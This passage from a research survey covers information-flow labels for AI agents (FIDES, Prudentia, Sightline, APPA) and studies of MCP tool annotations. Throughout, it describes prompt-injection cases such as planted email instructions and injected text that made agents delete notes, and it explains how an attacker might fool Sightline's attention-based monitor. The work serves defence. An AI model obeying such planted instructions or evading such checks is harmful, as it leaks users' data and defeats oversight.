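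Integrity has a matching rule, the low-water mark, which Kenneth Biba described in 1977 alongside the strict policy. A program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. LOMAC, a Linux security module from around 2000, applied the idea to ordinary software. A program that read from the network dropped to a low level and could no longer change protected system files. Under a low-water rule, a program can lose the right to save a file it was already editing.

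*Language-Based Agent Control* tested a low-water rule on agents, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Whenever a model read untrusted data, its privileges fell to those of the data's source. To simulate a worst case, the researchers forced sub-agents to obey any planted instruction they read. Without the rule, 16–42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, none did, but the share of tasks agents completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

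In a 2003 survey of language-based security, Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers discussed label creep as a weakness of systems that raise labels while a program runs. One alternative they described was to analyse the program's code. Suppose a program reads a customer's private address and today's exchange rate, then prints the rate. A compiler can trace each variable and establish that the address never reaches the output, so the output needs no private label. This doesn't work for a language model. Xu, Li and colleagues explain in *Sightline* (2026) that no code describes what happens inside the model.

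### A session in which every label is correct

Suppose Nadia, who runs a shop, asks an agent to find a restaurant for dinner with a client. The agent reads Nadia's calendar and some restaurant reviews. Nadia then types in new opening hours and asks the agent to post them on the shop's public website.

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia asks for a restaurant | trusted, public | trusted, public |
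| The agent reads the calendar | trusted, private | trusted, private |
| The agent reads the reviews | untrusted, public | untrusted, private |
| Nadia types the opening hours | trusted, public | untrusted, private |

All four labels in the middle column are correct, but the context's label is now (untrusted, private), the top of the lattice. A policy that bars public posting from such a context will block the post about opening hours. The hours contain nothing from the calendar or the reviews, but both would be in the model's context when it writes the post.

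Nadia could start a new session, which clears the context and its label. This is safe if the task needs nothing from the old session. It works poorly for long projects, because the agent would either lose everything it had learned or reload it from memory with the old labels attached.

### Hidden variables and planning around labels

FIDES avoids some label creep by hiding untrusted tool results in variables. In Nadia's session, it could store the reviews in a variable and have the quarantined model pick a restaurant from them. The planner's context would then stay (trusted, private). But the planner isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable needlessly and restrict the rest of the session.

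*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner called Prudentia to address this. Prudentia adds each tool's policy to the tool's description and gives the model the current label of its context. Before it opens a variable, it is meant to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the data becomes trusted and the context keeps its label.

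Endorsement can spare the user many interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the agent opened the email without endorsement, its context would become untrusted and the user would have to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email, that one approval is enough. When no consequential calls will follow, Prudentia can open the email without asking and accept the stricter label.

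The researchers measured how often agents needed a person's approval on AgentDojo's tasks, with no attack under way. They compared Prudentia, FIDES and an ordinary agent run with and without label checks. Without the checks, the ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential call. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model, with approvals totalled over the tasks each agent completed.

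| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o3-mini, Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks only involved commenting or upvoting, so the agent never needed to read the untrusted posts.

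Endorsement creates a new risk. Suppose an attacker had added an eleventh item to the list, asking the agent to forward a payroll file. With separate approvals, the user would see a specific request to send that file to a stranger. With endorsement, the user has to spot the item before endorsing the email, because the label checks won't flag it afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the legitimate calls and stop the malicious ones, so their results show how many interruptions endorsement saves, but not how often people would endorse something harmful.

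### Keeping only the labels of inputs that mattered

Another approach is to let the model read everything and then estimate which inputs it used. In 2024 Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, proposed permissive propagation, which keeps only the labels of inputs that appear to have influenced the output. In Nadia's session, the post would keep the label of her message and lose those of the calendar and the reviews. The method depends on an accurate estimate of influence. If the reviews did shape the post but the estimate missed it, untrusted text would reach the website under a trusted label.

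Two obvious ways to estimate an input's influence on a model's output fail in predictable cases. The first is to remove the input and check whether the model would still have written the same output. If the same content appears elsewhere in the prompt, removing one copy changes little, so each copy looks irrelevant. An attacker could exploit this by repeating an instruction. The second is to measure how much a tiny change in the input would alter the output's probability. This measure contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it chose. When p is 0.999, the factor is 0.001, so an input that completely determined the answer can appear to have almost no effect.

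Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, uses the model's attention instead. Attention is how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, moves information from one position in a text to another. The researchers proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only along a path of attention. But models attend at least slightly to everything, and they also proved that an input can decide the output even if the model attends to it only faintly. Conversely, a model may attend strongly to a marker that separates two parts of a prompt without using it in the answer.

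Attention alone therefore can't prove that a label is safe to remove, so Sightline has to learn from examples. Xu and colleagues collected prompts from open-source programs, filled in realistic values and recorded the models' outputs. They used three large language models to judge whether each output reflected each input, then trained Sightline to recognize the patterns of attention that went with actual use of an input.

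The researchers then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a tool makes a given mistake, to choose a cut-off. They scored inputs known to have influenced an output and set the cut-off low enough to miss only a chosen share of them, such as 1%. The same limit holds on average for new calls if they resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

Across 2,103 groups of related code repositories, between 12% and 14% of the inputs never reached the output, so even a perfect tool could have removed only that share. With the cut-off set to miss about 1% of real influences, Sightline correctly removed between 44% and 66% of those unused inputs, depending on the model, or roughly 5–9% of all inputs.

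Xu and colleagues also replayed part of an agent's work under attack on AgentDojo, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. Sightline removed 50.0% of the surplus labels. It missed an average of 3.9% of real influences, with each episode counted equally. A policy like that of FIDES, which blocks consequential calls carrying an untrusted label, stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

That is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. Even if the 34 calls were independent, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The attacks also came from a standard benchmark. An attacker who knew about Sightline could search for wording that steers the model while producing the same attention pattern as an input the model didn't use. The statistical guarantee would not cover such inputs, because they would differ from those used to set the cut-off.

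The gain in usefulness is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues counted labels removed rather than tasks completed. A single remaining "untrusted" label is enough to block a call. If the tool removes each surplus label with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it has a 25% chance of removing all of them from a call with two and about a 3% chance from a call with five. Removing half the surplus labels may therefore unblock far fewer than half the calls.

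Sightline is at least fast, taking between 0.12 and 0.20 seconds per call. An open model could analyse another model's recorded calls about as accurately as that model could analyse its own, so a developer could use Sightline with a commercial model whose internals are secret.

### Labels for single memories

Label creep also spreads to the memories that an agent saves. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a session containing a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and a web page excerpt (untrusted, public). The join of these labels is (untrusted, secret). If every memory from the session took that label, the agent could hardly use even the preference.

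AgentKernel, their design for an operating system for agents, would label each memory separately. It would divide the conversation into segments whose sources it knows, extract possible memories, and find which segments support each one. It would then search for the least restrictive label that still leaves the memory adequately supported. A memory of the shop's hours would need only Nadia's message as support, so its label could be (trusted, public).

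Sometimes no single label is the least restrictive. Suppose the private email and the web page both state that a client's office has moved. The memory of the move could be labeled (trusted, secret) based on the email alone, or (untrusted, public) based on the web page alone. Neither label is less restrictive in both trust and secrecy, so AgentKernel would keep both as alternatives instead of joining them.

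The weak point is the division into segments. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundary between sources, causing the system to give a memory too lenient a label. For instance, a web page might include a sentence worded like one of the user's own instructions. They accept this risk because labelling whole sessions avoids it but leaves most memories unusable.

They also rely on a backstop that limits which files and network addresses a tool can reach, whatever the label. It would stop a mislabelled memory from causing a connection to an unknown server, but it would help less if the agent emailed the wrong person through a mail server it is allowed to use. *AgentKernel* describes an architecture but does not measure how often segmentation fails, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

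### Tools that arrive without labels

When a tool has no label, software that assumes the worst can restrict the whole session because of that one tool, while software that assumes the best may let an attacker's text through. APPA, the permission system by Kravchenko and colleagues, records that the source is unknown and lets the agent carry on until a check depends on the missing label.

At that point APPA runs a cast, a procedure a developer registered in advance to turn an unknown label into a definite one. Suppose an unlabelled tool returns a customer record and the agent wants to email it to a colleague. A cast might look up who may open the record and return the list of readers. If no cast applies, or the cast fails, APPA blocks the email.

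Each cast has a ceiling, a limit on how lenient its answer may be. For example, if a developer set a ceiling of {sales team} for customer records, APPA would reject an answer of "everyone" from a malfunctioning cast. A cast also can't relax any label that the session already has, so it can prevent unnecessary restrictions but not reverse old ones.

The ceiling limits how bad an error can be, but not how often errors happen. If the ceiling for some web text is "untrusted", no cast, faulty or sound, can make the text trusted. If the ceiling is "trusted", a classifier that misjudges an attacker's page can give it too permissive a label, and APPA will accept that label. The proof that casts are as safe as full labelling assumes that each cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one.

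When the session's label already blocks an action, APPA looks for permitted ways to proceed, such as asking for approval or running an approved procedure that removes secrets. It can also send a temporary branch of the agent to read risky material.

These routes accounted for much of APPA's usefulness in the experiments. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues devised, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its tasks. It completed 35% without the suggested ways forward and 56.5% without branches. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. However, the results depend on the developers having supplied correct policies and procedures.

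### Declassification, endorsement and robust declassification

Some restrictions are correct but still need to be lifted. A company may decide to publish its sales figures, which requires declassification, or letting more people read the data. A user may want the agent to follow instructions in a stranger's email, which requires endorsement, or letting the data influence more actions. Military systems gave trusted subjects the power to make such changes. An agent needs a narrower rule, because an attacker who can't read a secret may still be able to persuade the agent to release it.

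Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers addressed this danger in 2001 with robust declassification. An attacker must not be able to use the release mechanism to learn more than the system meant to reveal, so untrusted data may not decide whether a release happens or what it contains. Prudentia and FIDES apply a version of this to tools that send data out. For data d and a group of recipients R, the policy allows the call if

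the call and its relevant arguments are trusted, or R ⊆ readers(d)

In a trusted context, the software treats the agent's decision to send data as the user's wish, so the agent may send it to new readers. In an untrusted context, the agent may send the data only to people who could already read it. An attacker's email can therefore prompt the agent to send a report to someone on the report's list of readers, but not to the attacker.

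If FIDES had kept the reviews in a hidden variable, the context would have been (trusted, private) when Nadia asked for the post, and the rule would have let the agent post her opening hours even after reading the calendar. The rule would also have let through a calendar entry that the model had included by mistake, because it guards against outside influence but not against the model's own errors.

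Robust declassification also makes secrecy depend on integrity labels. In the GitHub example, marking the public issue "trusted" was enough to release a private file, even though the file itself was labelled correctly.

Endorsement can have the same effect. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because the right decision about a release depends on the situation, and they thought a person could judge that better one call at a time. Yet when a user endorses an email, the context stays trusted, and under the policy above a trusted context may release private data. A user who meant only to let the agent work through a to-do list could therefore also allow it to send out confidential files. Kolluri and colleagues do not report this happening, but it follows from the two rules.

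### Human approval and approval fatigue

When a user clicks "allow" on a call that the labels block, they perform a declassification or endorsement. APPA limits its scope by tying each approval to the exact call, including its recipient and contents. The session's label doesn't change, and the agent can't reuse the approval for another message, so the user has to approve the next message too.

Frequent requests may make people careless. Kolluri and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which users approve requests out of habit without considering each one, and cite earlier research on other kinds of warnings. Kravchenko and colleagues raise the same concern and cite a 2013 field study of browser warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt. In that study, people clicked through most of one browser's warnings about insecure connections but heeded most warnings about malware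 and phishing. Repeated warnings can lose their effect, but how much seems to depend on what they warn about and how.

None of this measures how often people approve harmful calls by agents. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed that people answered them correctly, while Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work. A person facing 17 requests will probably read each more carefully than one facing 48, but neither team tested this. Endorsement makes the comparison harder still, because one request can replace ten and a careless approval can do more harm.

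People may also approve a bad request because they can't understand it. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives an example of the kind of command that the coding agent Claude Code asks users to approve. The command is one long line that changes to another folder, edits a configuration file, runs a set of tests and saves the results to a log. A user who wants to confine the agent to one folder has to work out whether the command stays inside it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that requests could display the data's labels and origin, since attackers can't alter the labels, but warn that attackers might manipulate the rest of what the user sees.

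### Whether strict labels lead people to loosen them

According to a common argument, restrictive errors cause permissive ones because people whose work keeps getting blocked will mark more data "trusted", widen the lists of readers or turn the checks off. There is strong evidence that restrictive errors block legitimate work. Label checks kept agents from finishing many harmless tasks in the FIDES experiments, and the high-water mark locked ADEPT-50's users out of their own files. There is much less evidence about what people do after they are blocked.

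Schaefer's memoir describes users getting round a scheduling rule on an earlier computer at the System Development Corporation. Programs that rarely produced output had to wait in a slower queue, so users filled their programs with pointless single-character output to make the programs count as interactive. The staff added more queues and countermeasures, and a few users eventually altered the scheduling software while it was running. The machine had no memory protection, so little stopped them. Schaefer believed that they only wanted to get their work done faster. Schaefer also describes frustration with the labels on ADEPT-50, but no attempt to evade them.

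Designers, on the other hand, have openly loosened label rules because the strict versions blocked too much. Bell and LaPadula made an exception for trusted subjects. Zou and colleagues accept that some memories may get too lenient a label, and Xu and colleagues let users of Sightline choose what share of real influences to miss. In these cases, restrictive errors led designers to accept a greater risk of permissive ones. They did so deliberately and described the risk, unlike a developer who quietly relabels a tool to make an error message disappear.

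Overclassification has persisted in government for decades, which suggests that labels do not inevitably loosen. But officials have strong reasons to mark too much, and a developer building an agent has nearly the opposite incentives. A false "untrusted" label breaks the product immediately, while a false "trusted" label may cause no trouble for months, and the developer can often change the label without involving anyone else. Developers will therefore plausibly loosen labels more readily than officials do, but this is an inference from their incentives. The experiments on agents recorded blocked calls and unfinished tasks, but did not track whether developers corrected a label, relaxed it or switched off the check.

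## How often tool labels are missing or wrong

Researchers have counted annotated tools more often than they have checked whether the annotations are right. Depending on the sample, between 26% and 82% of MCP tools have no annotations. The one large study of accuracy suggests that 5 to 11% of destructive tools, and possibly more, are annotated as safe. There is less evidence about trust labels themselves, and it comes mostly from small tests of automatic labelling.

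### What a wrong annotation would let through

For servers without trust labels, Microsoft suggests a rule that would "unconditionally" allow any tool marked read-only and closed-world, whatever the agent had read beforehand. A hijacked agent could then freely use a file-deleting tool that was wrongly marked read-only, or leak private data through a tool that was wrongly marked closed-world and sends its arguments to an outside service.

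Microsoft would also use the open-world annotation to infer a label for the tool's results, but the inferred label can be wrong even when the annotation is right. Suppose a tool searches a company's own database of support tickets. Its developer could reasonably mark it closed-world, since it contacts nobody outside the company. But customers wrote the tickets, and a host that marks only open-world results as untrusted would not mark these as untrusted.

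Some products already rely on annotations. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and software development kits (SDKs, toolkits for building agents). OpenAI's Codex CLI asks the user before a tool call unless the server has marked the tool non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. Microsoft's code editor VS Code skips its usual prompt for tools marked read-only. Marking a tool destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41, because they either asked anyway or never asked.

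In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) suggests that a host might use annotations to automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server and to ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. The post also mentions open proposals for fields closer to trust labels, which would record whether a tool reads private data, is exposed to untrusted content or can send data out. The four existing annotations don't directly record any of these.

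### How many tools have annotations

The largest count comes from Trofimov and Novikov's *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026). On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public directory that then listed 18,688 servers. About half of the servers offered a network address, and they asked each of these for its list of tools, without calling any of the tools. They received lists from 4,838 servers, with a total of 98,291 tools.

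Of these tools, 26.0% had no annotations and 61.7% had all four. But one publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% had no annotations and 30.3% had all four.

The publisher seems to have used a template for its annotations. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appeared on 39.9% of all tools but on only 7.3% of those from other publishers. The template may well be accurate for most of the tools it covers, but a single mistake in it could affect thousands of them. Tens of thousands of identical annotations are also weak evidence of how carefully developers choose them.

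Servers set the destructive field, the annotation that deals with risk, on 65.8% of tools, but it has no meaning on a tool marked read-only. The field was meaningful on only 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% of tools declared a destructive action. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes the last two figures.

The census covered only servers that run remotely. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 registry entries distributed through npm, a library of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were unavailable.

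The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on all of them and 122 had none, so developers apparently made the choice for whole servers at a time. The sample therefore contains 194 separate decisions rather than 2,766. Of these servers, 63% had no annotations (95% confidence interval about 56% to 70%).

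Afsar had earlier applied the same method to a hand-picked list of 24 well-known servers, found that 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, and concluded that curated lists make coverage look better than it is. But popular projects do not always have better coverage. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools from 100 popular GitHub projects. They searched for vulnerability reports in February 2026, so they probably collected the tools before the two summer counts, and developers may have added annotations since.

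| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of npm servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

None of these figures is an error rate. A host that follows MCP's cautious defaults treats a tool without annotations as destructive and open-world. If the tool is harmless, the missing annotation works like a restrictive error and causes needless prompts. If the tool is destructive, the default is right. On a host that ignores annotations, leaving them out has no effect.

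### Whether the annotations are accurate

Yao and colleagues studied label accuracy as part of a larger study of whether anyone asks a person before an agent does something hard to undo. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Their sample was the 200 most popular of the 17,554 eligible GitHub repositories from the official registry, plus 800 chosen at random from the rest.

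A rule-based program, the extractor, found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. It looked for signs such as a destructive annotation or the word "delete" in a tool's name. The researchers set aside 100 tools they had used to develop the program, then drew 366 of the flagged tools for close study.

Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, then read the code separately. They decided whether each tool was destructive and how, if at all, its server asked for confirmation. The models agreed about destructiveness on 89% of tools. Since most of the tools were destructive, they would often have agreed by luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

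κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The models' kappa was 0.70 for destructiveness, which implies that they would have agreed on about 63% of tools by chance. It was 0.93 for the type of confirmation. A third model, from Anthropic, settled the disagreements, after which 269 tools were classed as destructive.

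Two people checked a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about confirmation on 58 tools, and about destructiveness on 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements about destructiveness, the models called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The models also classified confirmation correctly in 24 real tools and in 30 servers written for the test. The researchers had altered most of the real tools so that the correct answer was known. The classification is therefore fairly reliable, with some tendency to call too many tools destructive.

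#### What the 5.4% counts

The researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 hosts and SDKs, and asked whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. The call would need no human approval in 74.9% of all pairs, or in 60.7% of pairs involving the 25 finished applications.

They then calculated that the share of pairs with no approval would drop to 5.4% if every host asked the user before calling any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. In the remaining pairs, the server labels a destructive tool as safe and does not ask for confirmation itself.

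Although the percentage counts pairs, it works out as a share of tools. In the imagined case every host follows the same rule, so the choice of host no longer matters. If wₜ is the weight that makes tool t represent similar tools outside the sample, then

5.4% = (sum of wₜ over destructive tools declared safe and not confirmed) / (sum of wₜ over all destructive tools)

The 5.4% figure doesn't measure how often people run the mislabelled tools, because it is not a share of users or of calls. If all the tools had equal weight, 5.4% of 269 would be about 15 tools, and reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

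The figure also leaves out destructive tools that the extractor never flagged. The researchers had the models list every tool in 40 of the repositories. Of the 1,519 tools listed, 319 were destructive, and the extractor had flagged only 54 of those. Adding the missed tools to the estimate raised the unapproved share to at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the researchers assumed that tools the extractor had not found had no annotations, so the host would ask for approval to use them.

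The rise makes sense because a destructive annotation was one of the extractor's reasons for flagging a tool, so correctly marked tools were more likely to enter the original sample. The extractor could easily miss a tool with an ordinary name and a false "read-only" mark.

Both figures may be too high as measures of wrong annotations, because MCP's destructive field covers only deleting and overwriting, while the researchers' definition also includes sending messages and moving money. A developer could honestly mark an email tool "non-destructive", since sending an email only adds a message, and the study would count it as a destructive tool declared safe. The number of such cases is unclear. The result for the user is the same, because a host following the rule would send the email without asking.

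#### How far a host could rely on a "safe" annotation

A host needs to know how likely a tool is to be destructive when its server declares it safe. That depends on how many harmless tools carry the same annotation. Suppose 210 of 1,000 tools are destructive, which is roughly the proportion in the 40 repositories. If 10.6% of those 210 are declared safe, the host would wrongly let 22 through.

Suppose that half of the 790 harmless tools are also declared safe. There would then be 417 "safe" tools, and about 5% of them would be destructive. If only a fifth of the harmless tools were declared safe, there would be 180 "safe" tools, and about 12% would be destructive. Both shares of harmless tools are assumptions, but the comparison shows that poor coverage can make "safe" annotations less trustworthy even if the number of false ones stays the same.

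The cautious rule also causes needless prompts. Some of the tools that the extractor flagged were not destructive, and most of these lack an annotation that would let the host skip the prompt. In the 25 applications, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve one of these tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% under the rule. The share for all harmless tools is probably different, because these had already looked suspicious. Yao and colleagues note that a host could ask about everything not marked read-only, which would catch tools wrongly marked "non-destructive" but add still more prompts.

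Even a correct annotation gives no protection if the host ignores it. The researchers built a small server with a tool for deleting notes and marked the tool destructive. They asked agents to list the notes and delete one, but planted text in the list that told the agent to delete a second note. They tested five low-cost models on four SDKs, and in 180 of 400 runs the model tried to delete the second note. Every attempt succeeded because none of the SDKs asked for approval.

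### Whether descriptions match the code

There is more evidence about the plain-English descriptions of tools that models are given. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that counted annotations in popular projects, built a program called DCIChecker to compare these descriptions with the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* reports the results of running it on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python.

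For each tool, DCIChecker collects the main function, the other functions it calls, and any sensitive operations such as sending data over the network. It then gives the description and the code to a language model twice, asking once whether they are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the two explanations and decide.

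DCIChecker's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. On 400 real tools that the researchers checked by hand, it found 47% of the inconsistencies with the first prompt alone. With the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false. With all three prompts, it found 97.46% of the inconsistencies, and 96.00% of its reports were correct.

DCIChecker reported inconsistencies in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share is 11.20%. 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the same habits and templates across a server's tools.

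#### How many cases DCIChecker misses

The 97.46% is too optimistic for the full collection. Half of the 400 test tools came from those DCIChecker had reported, while it reported only about a tenth of the tools overall. Missed cases hide among the tools it passes, so a test with relatively few of those tools undercounts them. In the test, 5 of the 200 tools it had passed were in fact inconsistent. Applying the test's rates to all 17,030 tools with descriptions gives

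- correct reports: 0.96 × 1,907 ≈ 1,831
- missed cases: 0.025 × 15,123 ≈ 378
- share found: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

The estimate is based on only five errors, so the true share could plausibly lie between 68% and 94%. On the central estimate, about 13% of the tools with descriptions are inconsistent, rather than 11.20%.

#### Why an inconsistent description is not a wrong trust label

Most of the inconsistencies have little to do with trust. The most common type, at 35.4% of cases, is a tool description that lists something the code doesn't do. For example, one tool is described as providing weather forecasts but actually looks up exchange rates. An agent that calls it will fail at its task, but a host that marks its output "untrusted" because it comes from an outside service would still be labeling it correctly.

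Undeclared side effects, which make up 24.8% of the cases, are more relevant. This category covers heavy resource use, changes to stored data and information leaks. It includes about 470 tools, or 2.5% of the 19,200. The true number may be higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem. In one example, a tool described as converting PDF files locally uploads them to an outside company. Anyone labelling it from its description would probably mark it closed-world, and Microsoft's rule could then let an agent send a confidential file through it.

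Even these cases are not in themselves label errors, because DCIChecker did not examine the tools' annotations or trust labels. The PDF tool's server might correctly mark it open-world despite the misleading description. Conversely, a tool might be accurately described as reading public comments while its developer labels the output "trusted", and DCIChecker would find nothing wrong.

#### MCPDiFF's comparison of whole servers

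Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the documents and code of 10,240 servers in *Don't believe everything you read*. Their program, MCPDiFF, uses language models to list the features in a server's code and in its documents, such as the README file, then measures how many of the coded features the documents mention.

| Share of features that match | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
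| 80% to nearly all | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Less than 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The last two groups make up the roughly 13% of servers that Li and colleagues regard as substantially mismatched. One server's documents described its GitHub integration as read-only, but its code included a function that changes user information. If the server's annotations repeated that claim, they would contain the kind of permissive error that matters. Another server's documents omitted functions for placing and cancelling financial trades.

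An incomplete README is weaker evidence than a false description, though. Some functions in the code may not be tools that an agent can call, and a large project may have more functions than its README has room to list. That lack of room could explain why full matches were less common among popular servers. Of the servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 53.5% matched fully, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. Severe mismatches were also rarer among popular servers, so the extra gaps were mostly modest.

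Li and colleagues do not report testing MCPDiFF against hand-checked cases. Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, and their version found 90 of the 197 real inconsistencies in their own test set. The comparison is somewhat unfair because MCPDiFF deliberately ignores cases where the code doesn't do what was promised, and the original might do better than the copy. Still, the result suggests that the 13% should not be treated as a precise rate.

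### How well automatic labellers spot untrusted output

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a search for security flaws, is the closest thing to a measurement of integrity labels. It examines whether a tool's name, description and list of inputs are enough to tell that the tool can return text written by an attacker. Deciding this is much the same as deciding whether to label the tool's output "untrusted".

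The researchers studied 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. They planted text in controlled tests and confirmed that 95 of the tools could pass an attacker's words to the model. They then compared two labellers built on the same language model. One was a simple agent that judged each tool and could then revise its answer. The other, MCPSEC, identified the possible sources of each piece of a tool's output before assessing the risk.

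| Labeller | Tools marked as risky, of 177 | Confirmed risky tools missed, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 98 | 14 |
| MCPSEC | 143 | 1 |
| Marking every tool risky | 177 | 0 |

A missed tool corresponds to a permissive error, so the permissive error rate was 14.7% for the simple agent and 1.1% for MCPSEC. Twelve of the agent's 14 misses were in workplace and collaboration tools. The agent tended to classify an operation as a whole and to treat merging a code change or looking up a user's profile as a trusted action on a trusted platform. MCPSEC examined each field in the result and identified text that other people can write, such as the title of the change or the contents of the profile. A human developer could easily make the same mistake as the agent.

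A low rate of misses isn't enough, as the last row of the table shows. Marking everything "untrusted" misses nothing, but it would bring back all the label creep that stops agents from working. The researchers could not calculate a rate of restrictive errors because they did not establish that the other 82 tools were safe. They could not test some of those tools, either because testing would have been unethical or because it required a paid account.

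In another check, the researchers ran the 143 tools that MCPSEC had marked, and 104 passed on outside content in a form that could carry an attack. The other 39 returned only things like status messages, or no outside content. If these results are typical, roughly a quarter of MCPSEC's marks were unnecessary.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels that a model and people gave to 80 tools from InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. Both had the same information about each tool. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.92 on how trustworthy the tool's output was, 0.87 on whether the output was private, and 0.77 on how much harm the tool could do. In one disagreement, the people rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could help a phishing attack, while the model rated its sensitivity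 low.

High agreement shows that the model can reproduce people's judgements on these tools, but not that those judgements are right. If a tool's description doesn't mention that strangers can edit a field, the people and the model may both wrongly label the output "trusted". Benchmark tools also tend to have tidier descriptions than many real tools.

### Labels on data and on company documents

All these studies examine tools. An agent also needs labels for individual emails, files and database fields, and an accurate tool label is little evidence that those labels are accurate. For example, a mail tool may be correctly marked as returning untrusted text even though some of the messages come from the user's manager. To measure how often the labels on individual items are wrong, researchers would need to establish who could have written each item. The main experiments with label checks did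 not attempt this. Costa and colleagues, for instance, chose their labels for AgentDojo by looking at which fields the attacks used.

Confidentiality labels in companies can also be wrong. Employees or software may mark a document "public" or "confidential", and an agent that takes its labels from these marks will inherit any mistakes. The studies of MCP tools provide no error rate for such marks. The rates from government audits do not transfer, because company staff follow different rules from government classifiers and face different penalties. They may make more permissive errors, or different ones.

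## Who should assign the labels

A tool's author knows best what the tool does, but may gain from a label that is too lenient and seldom suffers the damage. The operator, the organisation running the agent, suffers much of the damage and knows its own data, so it has the best claim to the final decision. But no operator can inspect every tool or label every email by hand, so it needs automated labelling, warnings from tool authors and rules about sources.

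| Labeller | What it knows | What it gains from a wrong label | Does it answer for errors? | Can it keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's author | The code, but not where it will run | Fewer prompts, or an opening for an attack | Rarely | Yes, for tools |
| Registry | The code it has checked | More listings | Mainly through its reputation | Partly |
| Operator | Its own data, staff and partners | An agent that finishes more tasks | Yes | Only with rules and software |
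| User | The purpose of the task | Fewer interruptions | Often suffers the harm | No |
| Data's owner | Who should see the data | Little, unless the owner is an attacker | Suffers from leaks | No |
| Rule about sources | Where data came from | Nothing | No, but its writer can | Yes |
| Automated labeller | Whatever code and text it receives | Nothing | No, but its operator can | Yes |

### Tool authors and the dispute over MCP's hints

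*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, calls a tool's developer "ideally placed" to supply labels. For example, the developer of a tool that searches support tickets knows that customers write the tickets, and knows whether the tool sends the search terms to an outside service. Anyone else would have to work this out from the code, if they can get it. The developer can also label the tool once for everyone who installs it.

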